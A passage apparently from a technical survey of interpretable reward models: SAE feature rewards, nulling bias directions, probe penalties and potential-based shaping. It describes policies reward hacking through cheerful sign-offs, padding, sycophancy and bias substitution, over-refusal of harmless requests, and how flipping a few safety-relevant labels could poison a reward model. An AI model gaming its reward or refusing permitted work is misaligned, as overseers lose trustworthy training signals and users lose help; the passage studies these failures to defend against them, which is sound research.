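SARM's breakdown is exact because the score is simply the sum of the features' contributions. Whether the breakdown is informative depends on the features' names. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to name each feature from texts that activated it, and some of the names fit poorly. One text for the positively weighted feature "ethical considerations" is an offer to answer further questions. The feature "general advice" is active on a book recommendation that ends "Happy reading!" The same sentence about reusable code appears under both "general advice" and "calculations and programming".

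SARM computes its features only at the last token of a response, so some of the positively weighted features may partly track a pleasant ending. If so, a policy could earn reward with a cheerful sign-off, and a developer reading the breakdown would see that reward attributed to ethics.

A feature with a clear meaning in web text may also lose that meaning during preference training. The SAE encoder stays fixed while SARM learns from preferences, but the layers below it keep changing and can learn to activate a feature on any text that annotators liked. Zhang and colleagues collected their example texts after this training, so the names at least describe the finished model.

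Features chosen by comparing good and bad responses are also easily confounded. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the high-reward answers were longer than the low-reward ones, so a feature that separates the groups may indicate a finished solution rather than good reasoning. SparseRM's first step has the same weakness.

Defining the concepts before training avoids having to guess names for features afterward. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that predicts human-defined concepts and computes its score from them. Annotators must label the concepts, and the method reduces this work by requesting the labels likely to be most informative.

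The SAE also loses part of every activation. In SARM, whatever the encoder drops cannot affect the score. This keeps the breakdown of the score into features exact, but it can make the score less accurate. In SparseRM, for example, using feature strengths instead of projections lowered performance by about two percentage points. When researchers use an SAE to explain an existing reward model, the lost part can still affect the score, so the breakdown leaves part of the score unexplained.

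A large term in the sum may not mark a real cause of the score. *reward-lens* tested this on two ordinary reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using attention and feed-forward layers instead of SAE features. For each of the 64 layers, it computed the layer's direct contribution to the score. It then replaced the layer's activations on a preferred response with those from the dispreferred one and measured how much the score changed. If contributions reflected causes, ranking the layers by contribution and by score change would give similar orders, but the average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

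On one preference pair, Skywork's last feed-forward layer contributed the most (5.60), but replacing the first feed-forward layer's output had the largest effect (30.31). This makes sense because everything after the first layer depends on it, whereas other layers can compensate for a change in a late one. The test covered only three preference pairs per model, so the averages are rough.

SARM avoids this problem at its last step. The score is a weighted sum of the features, so setting zᵢ to zero removes exactly wᵢzᵢ from the score. But a policy can change the features only by changing its text, and that change passes through all the lower layers and may alter many features at once. The breakdown therefore shows how the features add up to one response's score, but it doesn't predict how the score would change if the policy rewrote the response.

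*reward-lens* also reports that Skywork's directions for "confidence" and "hedging" both align with the reward head (cosines of 0.261 and 0.245), and that adding either to the activations raises the score. The two concepts are near opposites, so at least one direction probably contains something besides what its label suggests.

Even with perfect feature labels, an interpretable reward model can reward the wrong behavior. If annotators like flattery, the flattery feature gets a positive weight, and someone has to notice that weight and decide to change it.

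### Training a policy against a feature-based reward

Few experiments have trained a policy against a feature-based reward. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy against SARM. *reward-lens* describes it as an open question whether an edit to a reward model carries over to a policy trained on it.

SparseRM was tested as a filter on training data, which puts little pressure on its features because the policy gets no extra reward for raising a pair's score once the pair passes. In each of five rounds, the policy wrote a better and a worse response to each prompt, SparseRM discarded the pairs it scored in the opposite order, and the policy trained on the rest with DPO. With Gemma-2-9B, the final policy preferred the safer response in 79.9 per cent of SafeRLHF test pairs, compared with 78.1 per cent without filtering and 78.7 per cent when the filter used full activations. Liu and colleagues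 suggest that the selected directions are more reliable than full activations on text the policy wrote itself. The results point in that direction on all three datasets, but with 1,000 test pairs, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is larger than the gap between the two filters.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real test. They started with a policy that had already learned to exploit its reward model during reinforcement learning. Without using that reward model, they trained a new network to score the policy's responses above those of the model it was trained from. They then fitted an SAE to the network's last activations, penalising both the usual reconstruction error and any difference between the scores computed from the original and reconstructed activations. The resulting score is a weighted sum of features, much like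 SARM's.

Next, they took about 100 to 500 examples of known exploits and flagged the features that contributed unusually much to the reward in those examples. In the test on length, they flagged 22 features. According to GPT-4o's descriptions, these fell into padding, restatement, needless caveats and general wordiness. They then trained the policy further with PPO, either leaving the flagged features out of the reward or penalizing them.

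| Training | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Flagged features left out | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

As in the overoptimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward stands in for human judgement. Its rise matters more than the fall in refusals, because the gold reward would probably not have risen if the policy had merely swapped one exploit for another. This is the best evidence so far that editing a feature-based reward can improve a policy. However, the editing depends on having examples of the exploit beforehand. A KL penalty also kept the policy close to its starting point, so the experiment says little about whether stronger optimisation would exploit weaknesses in the remaining features.

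Other work uses SAE features in reinforcement learning without making them the whole reward. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives tokens more credit when their features resemble those in correct answers to the same question, and less when they resemble those in wrong answers. Average maths scores rose by up to 6.63 per cent. A checker still verified every final answer, so the policy had less to gain from exploiting the features.

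### Is a smaller reward model harder to exploit?

Many reward models with 100 million adjustable parameters can fit 1,000 preference pairs, including some that rank responses by things no annotator cared about. A head with 130,000 parameters on a fixed language model can represent far fewer of these reward models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) cites several studies in which freezing a network and retraining only its last layer greatly improved robustness.

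Another approach restricts the information a reward model uses, rather than its parameters. InfoRM, the method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), adds to the preference loss a penalty that limits how much information about a response the model's internal summary can retain. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with InfoRM reached a gold reward of 3.95, compared with 3.52 for ordinary PPO.

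The opposing argument is that a simple reward gives the same score to very different responses. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute much reward hacking to this kind of compression, because the policy drifts towards whichever equally rewarded behaviour is easiest to produce. A weighted sum is especially prone to this problem. In the three-feature example, a friendly closing adds 0.7 whether the answer above it is right or wrong. A more flexible model could learn that the closing is worthless after a wrong answer, but a weighted sum cannot unless one of its features already combines the closing with the answer's correctness.

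Measurements of model size support this second view less than they first seem to. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models allowed higher gold scores, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a similar result for DPO-style training, where a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. But larger models also have better activations, and a small head can be added to a large model. These results therefore support using a capable underlying model, but give little evidence about how large the part that learns from preferences should be.

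By this reasoning, SparseRM's design is more promising than SARM's because it restricts only the part that learns from preferences. SARM trains about 4 billion parameters and then passes the result through at most 192 active features. This leaves a short list of things to maximise but provides little of the protection against fitting the preference data wrongly.

Readable feature names help the developer monitor training, provided the names are accurate. The developer can log each feature's average contribution to the reward and notice, for instance, that friendly closings contribute more and more while worked steps contribute the same amount. The names don't help the policy, because reinforcement learning finds whatever raises the score by trial and error, whether or not the features are named.

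To find out whether a feature-based reward model produces a better policy than an ordinary one, someone would have to train the same policy against each, build both reward models from the same language model and preference pairs, and have an independent judge compare the results. Benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear heads on frozen vision-language models. It found that retraining on checked outputs from the policy made the reward model better at picking that policy's best captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

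## Removing an unwanted feature from an existing reward model

Most reward models have an ordinary scalar head, and retraining one to fix a single unwanted preference is expensive. Fein and colleagues avoid this by nulling the unwanted direction p in the activation h just before it reaches the head, with an adjustable strength α:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, which they use in all but one experiment, this removes everything along p. To remove several directions at once, they first make them perpendicular to each other so that they don't subtract the same part twice.

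As a toy example of the effect, suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for correctness and the second for length, so that p = (0, 1). The head has weights w = (1, 0.6). A long wrong answer has the activation (1, 3), and a short right answer has (2, 1).

| Answer | No nulling | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, wrong | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Short, right | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

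Before nulling, the wrong answer scores 2.8 and the right answer 2.6, because length contributes 1.8 to the wrong answer's score. With α = 1, the right answer scores 2 and the wrong answer 1. The head's effective weight on length is 0.6(1 − α), which is zero at α = 1 and negative above it. At α = 1.5, the model penalizes longer answers, which is one form of overcorrection.

Suppose that part of quality also lies along p, so the second number rises when an answer explains a step that the reader needs. A right answer with the explanation, at (2, 2), scores 3.2 before nulling, and the bare right answer scores 2.6. After nulling, both score 2, so the model no longer ranks the explained answer higher. The actual length direction probably has this problem to some degree. Fein and colleagues prompted for the wordier answers by asking for more explanation and detail on each step, so the direction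 should contain some explanation as well as length.

### Length, hedging and position in five reward models

Three of the reward models tested belong to the recent Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the last is an older model built on DeBERTa. In the length test, each reward model compared a wrong answer to a maths question with a right answer that was either concise or padded to more than twice the length. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model preferred the right answer, before and after nulling.

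| Reward model | Concise right answer | Verbose right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7 per cent accuracy on verbose answers reflected only a bias towards long text. The four newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. AllenAI's model lost 25 points of accuracy when the right answer was padded. Nulling closed most of the gap in three of the newer models but less than a third of it in the fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B.

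Whether the models favour or penalise length also depends on the text. On RewardBench 2, the scores of all four newer models rise with length, and nulling the maths direction made that correlation slightly stronger (from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI). The correlation may be harmless, since longer responses to general prompts are often better, but it shows that these models penalise verbosity on padded maths answers and not on all text.

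For hedging, the ideal ranking puts a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. None of the five models came close to this ranking. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. After nulling, the effect ranged from a 1.8-point drop to a 3.6-point gain, depending on the model.

Nulling also weakened a preference that the models should have. When Skywork-Llama-8B could identify the right answer to a maths question, it had always preferred the plain version to the hedged one, but after nulling it did so only 60 per cent of the time. The result looks better on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where removing the blanket dislike of hedging made the model's preference depend much more on whether it could recognise the right answer. Before nulling, it preferred the plain version of the correct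 answer in 99 per cent of the cases it could judge correctly and 87 per cent of those it got wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 74 and 23 per cent.

A reward model has position bias if it scores an answer differently because of its place in a list of options. On multiple-choice maths, nulling reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 17.2 to 16.0, which is not a statistically significant change.

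### How much to remove

Fein and colleagues varied α in an experiment on stated confidence. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and correlated the version that scored best with whether the reward model could pick out the correct answer by itself. In a well-calibrated reward model, high confidence would score best only on questions where the model can pick out the correct answer.

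| Reward model | Untreated | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full removal (α = 1) more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but α = 1.5 destroyed it. This fits the toy example, where any α above 1 reverses the head's weight on the direction. The two Llama-based models had already lost most of their calibration at α = 1. Their confidence directions evidently contained information about correctness, like the useful explanation at (2, 2). The right strength therefore differs between models, and finding it requires answers of known correctness.

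### Whether the corrected model picks better answers

Applying all the corrections together lowered mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues tested statistically whether the loss was smaller than five points, a margin they took from the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. That margin is generous, but the largest observed loss was only 1.9 points, for AllenAI's model.

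Choosing the best of many candidates is harder than ranking fixed pairs, because one overrated response can spoil the choice. In the best-of-64 test, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 807 maths questions not used to fit the direction, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. Nulling length raised the mean accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent, while none of the other four models moved by more than 0.2 points. Those four had little to gain because their scores were already almost unrelated to length within each set of 64 answers.

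On open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, responses chosen by the corrected model beat those chosen by the uncorrected model in four of five cases, with length-adjusted win rates of 51 to 54 per cent. With AllenAI's model they won only 46 per cent of the time, even though nulling had moved the correlation between response length and score closer to zero.

Fein and colleagues applied no more optimisation pressure than best-of-64 sampling. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how a policy would respond to a corrected reward model over hundreds of updates.

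### Agreement with the user and familiar style

Nulling failed on sycophancy, which here means preferring an answer because the user suggested it. Fein and colleagues used only questions that each reward model answered correctly without a suggestion. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the models preferred the response that agreed in 24 per cent of cases (Skywork-Qwen-8B), 31 per cent (Skywork-Llama-8B), 43 per cent (Skywork-Qwen-0.6B), 58 per cent (AllenAI) and 63 per cent (DeBERTa).

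They built a direction from replies that agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion, and removed it. On BigBench, a broad collection of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B then followed wrong suggestions less often, down from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent of the time. But on questions it got wrong by itself, it also followed correct suggestions less often, down from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. On maths, AllenAI's model got worse in both respects, following wrong suggestions more often (up from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent) and correct ones far less often (down from 96.3 to 27.6 per cent).

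The difficulty is that the direction stands for agreement, and agreeing with a user is often right. To remove only the bad kind, one would need a direction along which justified and unjustified agreement differ. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate the two and got AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for separating long answers from short ones. (A policy can also learn sycophancy straight from preference pairs in DPO.)

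The other bias Fein and colleagues call resistant is a preference for the style of particular language models. They measured how probable a response was under one language model relative to the median of a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak when averaged over ten language models, about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The researchers argue that one linear correction can't remove this bias, because style is hard to separate from content and its effect varies with the prompt.

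Their evidence for this is weaker than for sycophancy. After they removed one direction, a linear classifier could detect style with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.62, which is no worse than the result for length. The stronger reason for caution is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may write better answers than some of the other models in the panel. In that case, part of the correlation reflects answer quality, and removing it would make the reward model worse.

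### Editing earlier layers

Nulling acts on the last layer, where many properties of the response are already mixed together. *SteerRM* removes formatting features much earlier in the model. It compares 500 responses in Markdown with the same responses in plain text, picks the ten SAE features that respond most strongly and consistently to the markup, and sets them to zero. Nearly all the candidate features are in the first few layers, where a feature can respond to something as specific as the asterisks around bold text.

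The method was tested on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has better formatting in hard pairs and the right answer has it in easy pairs. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on easy ones. When both answers had the same formatting, accuracy fell by 1.0 point. The drop on easy pairs is mostly a good sign, since some of the earlier accuracy there came from formatting. But much of the formatting bias remained. For one Skywork model, the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs shrank only from 41.6 to 27.4 points.

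Features chosen on that Skywork model also worked on other reward models, though removing them sometimes overcorrected. In the Tulu reward model, zeroing them raised accuracy on hard pairs, where the right answer is the plain one, from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent, but cut accuracy on easy pairs from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent. The model had acquired a slight preference for plain text, since it was now more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones.

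*SteerRM* also reports that subtracting the mean difference between Markdown and plain text, without an SAE, reduced average accuracy to between 48 and 60 per cent, and concludes that SAEs are necessary. The comparison is not quite fair to simpler methods, because this baseline subtracts the same vector from every activation, even when the response has no formatting, whereas nulling subtracts more when the feature is stronger. Just before a linear head, subtracting a fixed vector would lower every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. In early layers, it shifts the activations for plain text to values the model has rarely processed.

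In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) instead suppress individual neurons that correlate strongly with several predefined biases. These neurons make up less than 2 per cent of the total and are again mostly in early layers. Language models aligned on preference data labelled by the corrected 2- and 7-billion-parameter reward models did about as well on two chat benchmarks as models aligned using a leading 70-billion-parameter reward model. This is encouraging, although labelling data puts less pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does.

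### Averaging a feature out

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song et al., 2026) applies the idea to process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the finished response. In one example, the reward model gave a score of 0.973 to a step that requires x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

They blame confounders, meaning features such as stock phrases or step length that influence both how a solution is written and how annotators label it. Let X be the reasoning, Y its score and Z the confounder. An ordinary reward model learns

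E[Y | X] = Σ_z E[Y | X, Z = z] · P(Z = z | X)

in which the weights depend on whether this particular solution has the feature. Backdoor adjustment, a standard tool of causal inference, replaces them with the feature's overall frequencies:

E[Y | do(X)] = Σ_z E[Y | X, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

Suppose a stock phrase occurs in 30 per cent of all steps. A wrong step that contains it scores 0.9, but would score 0.4 without it. A correct step that lacks it scores 0.7, but would score 0.9 with it. The wrong step therefore ranks higher before adjustment. The adjustment averages each step's scores with and without the phrase, weighted by how often the phrase is present or absent across all steps. The wrong step then gets 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55, and the correct step gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.76.

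To do this with a real model, Song and colleagues train an SAE on each layer and label steps as reward hacking if they are wrong but score highly. They select the features whose average strength differs between these steps and all others (a t-statistic above 4 in absolute value). For each new step, they set the selected features to a range of typical values, have the model score the step each time, and average the scores, weighting each by how common its value is.

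If the score depended linearly on the feature, this would rank steps exactly as setting the feature to zero does, because the average would add the same constant to every score. The two methods differ only because the layers above the SAE are non-linear.

The adjusted scores guided a beam search, which keeps the four highest-scoring partial solutions at every step. Averaged over three policies and two reward models, accuracy rose from 57.3 to 60.2 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9 to 79.5 per cent on GSM8K. It improved for all twelve combinations of policy, reward model and benchmark. Intervening on the selected features lowered the scores of reward-hacking steps by about 0.04 on average and barely affected other steps, whereas intervening on randomly chosen features had almost no effect on either.

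The formula gives the true effect of the reasoning only if the selected features are all of the confounders and nothing else, which the selection can't guarantee. Every step in the reward-hacking group is wrong and most other steps are presumably right, so a feature that detects a kind of mistake would also pass the test, and averaging it out would discard information the reward model needs. With enough labelled steps, even a trivial difference between the groups gives a t-statistic above 4. A step's phrasing is also part of its text, so the data never contain the same step with different phrasing. The method creates those cases by editing activations, and assumes that the reward model responds to the edit as it would to a rewritten step. The accuracy gains are good evidence that the procedure helps, but they don't show that it recovers a causal effect.

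### Correcting the preference data

One can also use a reward model's features to find bad training examples and then retrain the model, instead of changing its activations. Shi and colleagues do this in SAFER with the 32 safety features that GPT-4o rated most relevant. For each response, they add up the strengths of the features associated with safe behaviour, subtract the strengths of those associated with unsafe behaviour, and divide by the number of tokens. They then compute a preference pair's safety score by subtracting the rejected response's value from the chosen one's. A low score suggests that the annotator chose the less safe response.

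Removing the lowest-scoring 4 per cent of pairs raised the safety score on RewardBench from 92.3 to 94.2 for a 1-billion-parameter reward model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for a 3-billion-parameter one. Removing random pairs left the smaller model between 91.2 and 93.0, depending on the number removed, so the gain is only a little larger than the noise. Removing more pairs, up to 10 per cent, did not help further.

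Shi and colleagues also ran the procedure in reverse, flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs to see how much damage this would do. The results for the smaller model were much clearer:

| Method, with 5% of labels flipped | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random pairs | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Pairs with the largest reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Pairs with the highest safety scores | 71.8 | 91.3 |

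Flipping only 0.5 per cent of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered the safety score to 83.1. The features therefore identify the pairs from which the model learns about safety, and its chat ability hardly depends on those pairs. This precision would also help an attacker with access to the data.

Only some of the low-scoring pairs are mistakes. In one, the user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught, and the annotator chose the response that explains how. That pair scores −2.28 and should be removed. In another, the user wants to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use, and the annotator preferred a helpful answer with a legal caveat to a flat refusal. It scores −3.94, so the filter would remove it before the other pair. Pairs like this teach a reward model not to favour needless refusals, and a filter that uses only safety features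 will tend to remove them.

### Where the pressure goes after a correction

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did train policies, but with a simpler correction than nulling. They used reinforcement learning with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, but on TriviaQA, where the policy has to write its own answer, accuracy fell from 56 to 41 per cent while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. They call this reward bias substitution, meaning that when a policy can no longer raise its reward through one bias, training pushes it towards another.

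The fall in accuracy is large but uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 29 to 52 per cent over four runs. There was also little length bias to correct, since training without the penalty lengthened responses only from 192 to 204 tokens. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of penalising length too heavily than of removing a real bias.

Their mathematical analysis explains why such side effects are likely. In the simplest case, features vary jointly according to a normal distribution in the starting policy's responses, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If a correction removes a weight a from length, its effect on the average level of any other feature j in the trained policy's responses is

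change in j = −(a/β) · Cov(length, j)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Hedging takes words, so confidence and length probably have a negative covariance, and taking away a reward for length makes the policy more confident. The same equation holds for true quality. If the starting policy's longer responses tend to be better, the correction lowers quality, and Lamparth and colleagues use the word overcorrection for any such loss that comes without a shift to another bias.

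The covariance in this equation is calculated over the starting policy's own responses, so a benchmark of fixed responses doesn't measure it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected reward model, with identical benchmark results, can succeed with one starting policy, shift the bias with another and lower quality with a third. They recommend testing a correction on at least two starting policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in each policy's responses after training. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed, including nulling, came with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

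Such a test must also account for the scale of the rewards. On RewardBench 2, the combined corrections of Fein and colleagues cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 10.7 to 5.5. Halving every reward has the same effect on training as doubling β, so a policy trained on the corrected model would stay closer to its starting point. It might exploit the reward less for that reason alone, so a fair comparison would need a proportionally lower β.

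## Using feature scores as rewards or penalties in reinforcement learning

Nulling removes a feature from the activations before a reward model computes its score. Another method leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts a feature's score from the reward it outputs. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) does this with a linear probe that measures sycophancy from the reward model's activations.

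They trained the probe on about 400 labelled replies. Agreeing with a user is often right, and this caused problems for the probe before it later made nulling fail. A probe trained only on questions of opinion gave all agreement a positive sycophancy score, so they added questions about film reviews, where the user could be right or wrong, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

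To test the penalty, they asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, telling it in some requests that the user liked or disliked the poem. They drew up to 32 pieces of feedback per request and kept the one with the highest reward. When they used the reward from UltraRM, a model with 13 billion parameters, alone, the user's opinion influenced the feedback more as the number of candidates grew. With the penalty, it influenced the feedback less. Selecting with another reward model, Starling-RM, already reduced this influence without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

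This test was easy for the probe because nearly a quarter of its training data was feedback on other poems, given to users who had said whether they liked those poems. The test also involved no reinforcement learning.

### From token scores to a single penalty

A feature penalty turns the reward r into

r′ = r − λs

where s is the feature score and λ the strength of the penalty. Fel and colleagues set out several choices that this formula leaves open.

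A reader usually gives a score for every token, so we have to combine the scores into a single value, s. For simplicity, this table uses one invented score per sentence, 0.9 for a bad sentence and 0.1 for a harmless one.

| Response | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad sentence, one harmless | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| One bad sentence, nine harmless | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Twenty harmless sentences | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

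The sum penalises the long harmless response most, so it mainly teaches the policy to be brief. A summed feature reward encourages length instead. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts. With the mean, the policy can dilute a bad sentence with padding. The maximum avoids both problems, but a second bad sentence then adds no penalty, and a single false alarm can determine the whole score.

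The strength λ has no natural unit, since reward models and probes score on unrelated scales. Papadatos and Freedman generated 32 responses to each of a set of prompts and chose λ so that, on average, the penalty varied 0.75 times as much as the reward among responses to the same prompt. This is the right comparison because only differences between such responses affect what the policy learns. The ratio holds for the starting policy but can change as the policy changes.

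Besides the policy or a fixed copy of it, the reader's underlying model can be the reward model or another model that reads the finished text. If it is the policy, one must also decide whether gradients flow through the score. The average score is the sum over all responses y of π(y|x) · s(y), and a change in the policy's weights can change both factors. By the product rule, the gradient is

∇(average s) = average of s(y) · ∇log π(y|x) + average of ∇s(y)

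The first term changes which responses the policy writes, while the second changes the activations the reader measures and therefore the score a given response receives. The second term can lower the penalty without changing the text. An attached score includes both terms, and detaching it removes the second. With a frozen reader, the second term is zero because the policy's weights don't affect s(y). When a detached reader runs on the current policy, its score for a fixed text still shifts as the policy trains, but no gradient acts directly on that score.

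### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Any added reward raises the worry that the policy will pursue the addition and neglect the original goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of addition that avoids this. In the case of a language model, let x₀ be the prompt and x_t the prompt plus the first t tokens of the response. Choose any function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each of these partial texts. The added reward for each new token is

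F_t = γΦ(x_{t+1}) − Φ(x_t)

where γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight if it is below 1. The policy gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls. Over a response of T tokens, the additions sum to

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1)F_{T−1} = γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential of every finished response is set to zero, only −Φ(x₀) remains. This term depends only on the prompt, so it can't change which response is best. The same is true with a KL penalty, because a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels in the formula for the best policy.

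For example, suppose γ = 1 and a feature score is 0.2 at the prompt, 0.5 after one token and 0.9 after two, with the potential set to zero after the third and final token. The shaping terms are +0.3, +0.4 and −0.9, which sum to −0.2. If another response to the same prompt scored 0.1 after each of the first two tokens, its terms would be −0.1, 0 and −0.1, which also sum to −0.2. An ordinary bonus equal to the feature score after each of the first two tokens would add 1.4 to the first response's reward and 0.2 to the second's, which could easily reverse their ranking.

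*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any addition not of this form may make a worse policy look best. In a well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a destination received a bonus for progress but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states two of the conditions for this guarantee when potentials depend on the whole history, as they would for a language model. The discount must match the one applied to the main reward, and the final potential must be zero. A nonzero final potential stays in the sum and acts as an ordinary reward for finishing in a particular way.

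The effect of shaping is less clear if the potential changes during training, as it would if it came from the policy's own activations. *Length Value Model* (2026), which suggests using a prediction of the remaining length as the potential, warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly when the potential changes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a proof that the guarantee still holds. For language models, the two views are easy to reconcile if the same version of the potential is used for all the responses in a batch, because the shaping terms for each response still add up to a constant for its prompt, although that constant differs between batches.

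Most feature rewards in this field are meant to change the best policy, which potential-based shaping cannot do. If the task reward favours cheating, a potential built from a cheating feature would leave cheating as the best policy and could only change how fast the policy learns to cheat. Potential-based shaping makes sense when the main reward is already right, as with a checker for maths answers, and the feature only has to speed up learning. An ordinary feature penalty can correct a bad reward, but no theorem guarantees that it moves the policy in the right direction, so its effect has to be tested.

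### Rewarding a model for correcting its own mistakes

The most detailed experiment is in *Features as Rewards*, also from Goodfire, which uses reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) to try to reduce hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported factual claims, in long answers by Gemma-3-12B. Using a stronger model to check the claims millions of times during training would be expensive, so the researchers trained probes to predict that model's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

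The researchers first collected the labels. Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as biography, law and medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted nearly five million checkable claims from the answers and verified each one twice using web search. It found 65 per cent of them supported and 23 per cent unsupported, with the rest unclear. The researchers then showed Gemma its 1.1 million unsupported claims and had it maintain, correct or retract each one. Gemini judged that only 15 per cent of the corrections fixed the error, while 69 per cent of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

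From these labels they trained four probes:

- The localisation probe finds the tokens that make up each claim.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is a hallucination.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error without adding a new one.
- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the specific error.

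These probes are more flexible than linear probes. The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the other three use attention to combine information from many tokens.

During training, the policy answers a question and a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answer. The first two probes flag claims that have at least a 70 per cent chance of being hallucinations. In a separate context, the policy then writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. The frozen copy reads these too, and the correction or retraction probe scores them. Training doesn't change the frozen copy, so the policy can raise its score only by writing different text.

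A random example from the trained policy shows the difference between retracting a claim and correcting it. The policy had written that the European Commission blocked a Siemens takeover of Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005, but the decision came in 2019. It retracted the claim by saying it was not aware of such a decision in 2005. To correct the claim, it would have had to give the right year.

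The probes learned only whether a response resolves the error, so the original Gemma, prompted as a judge, also checks each response for bad writing. An illegible or badly formatted response receives −0.2. One that is vague, mentions the correction exercise or maintains the claim receives 0. Any other correction receives the correction probe's probability, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95, with the upper limit lowered to 0.65 if it fails a stricter check for specificity. A retraction receives the retraction probe's probability minus an adjustable penalty, all multiplied by 0.65. With no penalty, a retraction scored at 0.9 receives 0.585, less than a specific correction scored at 0.7 would receive.

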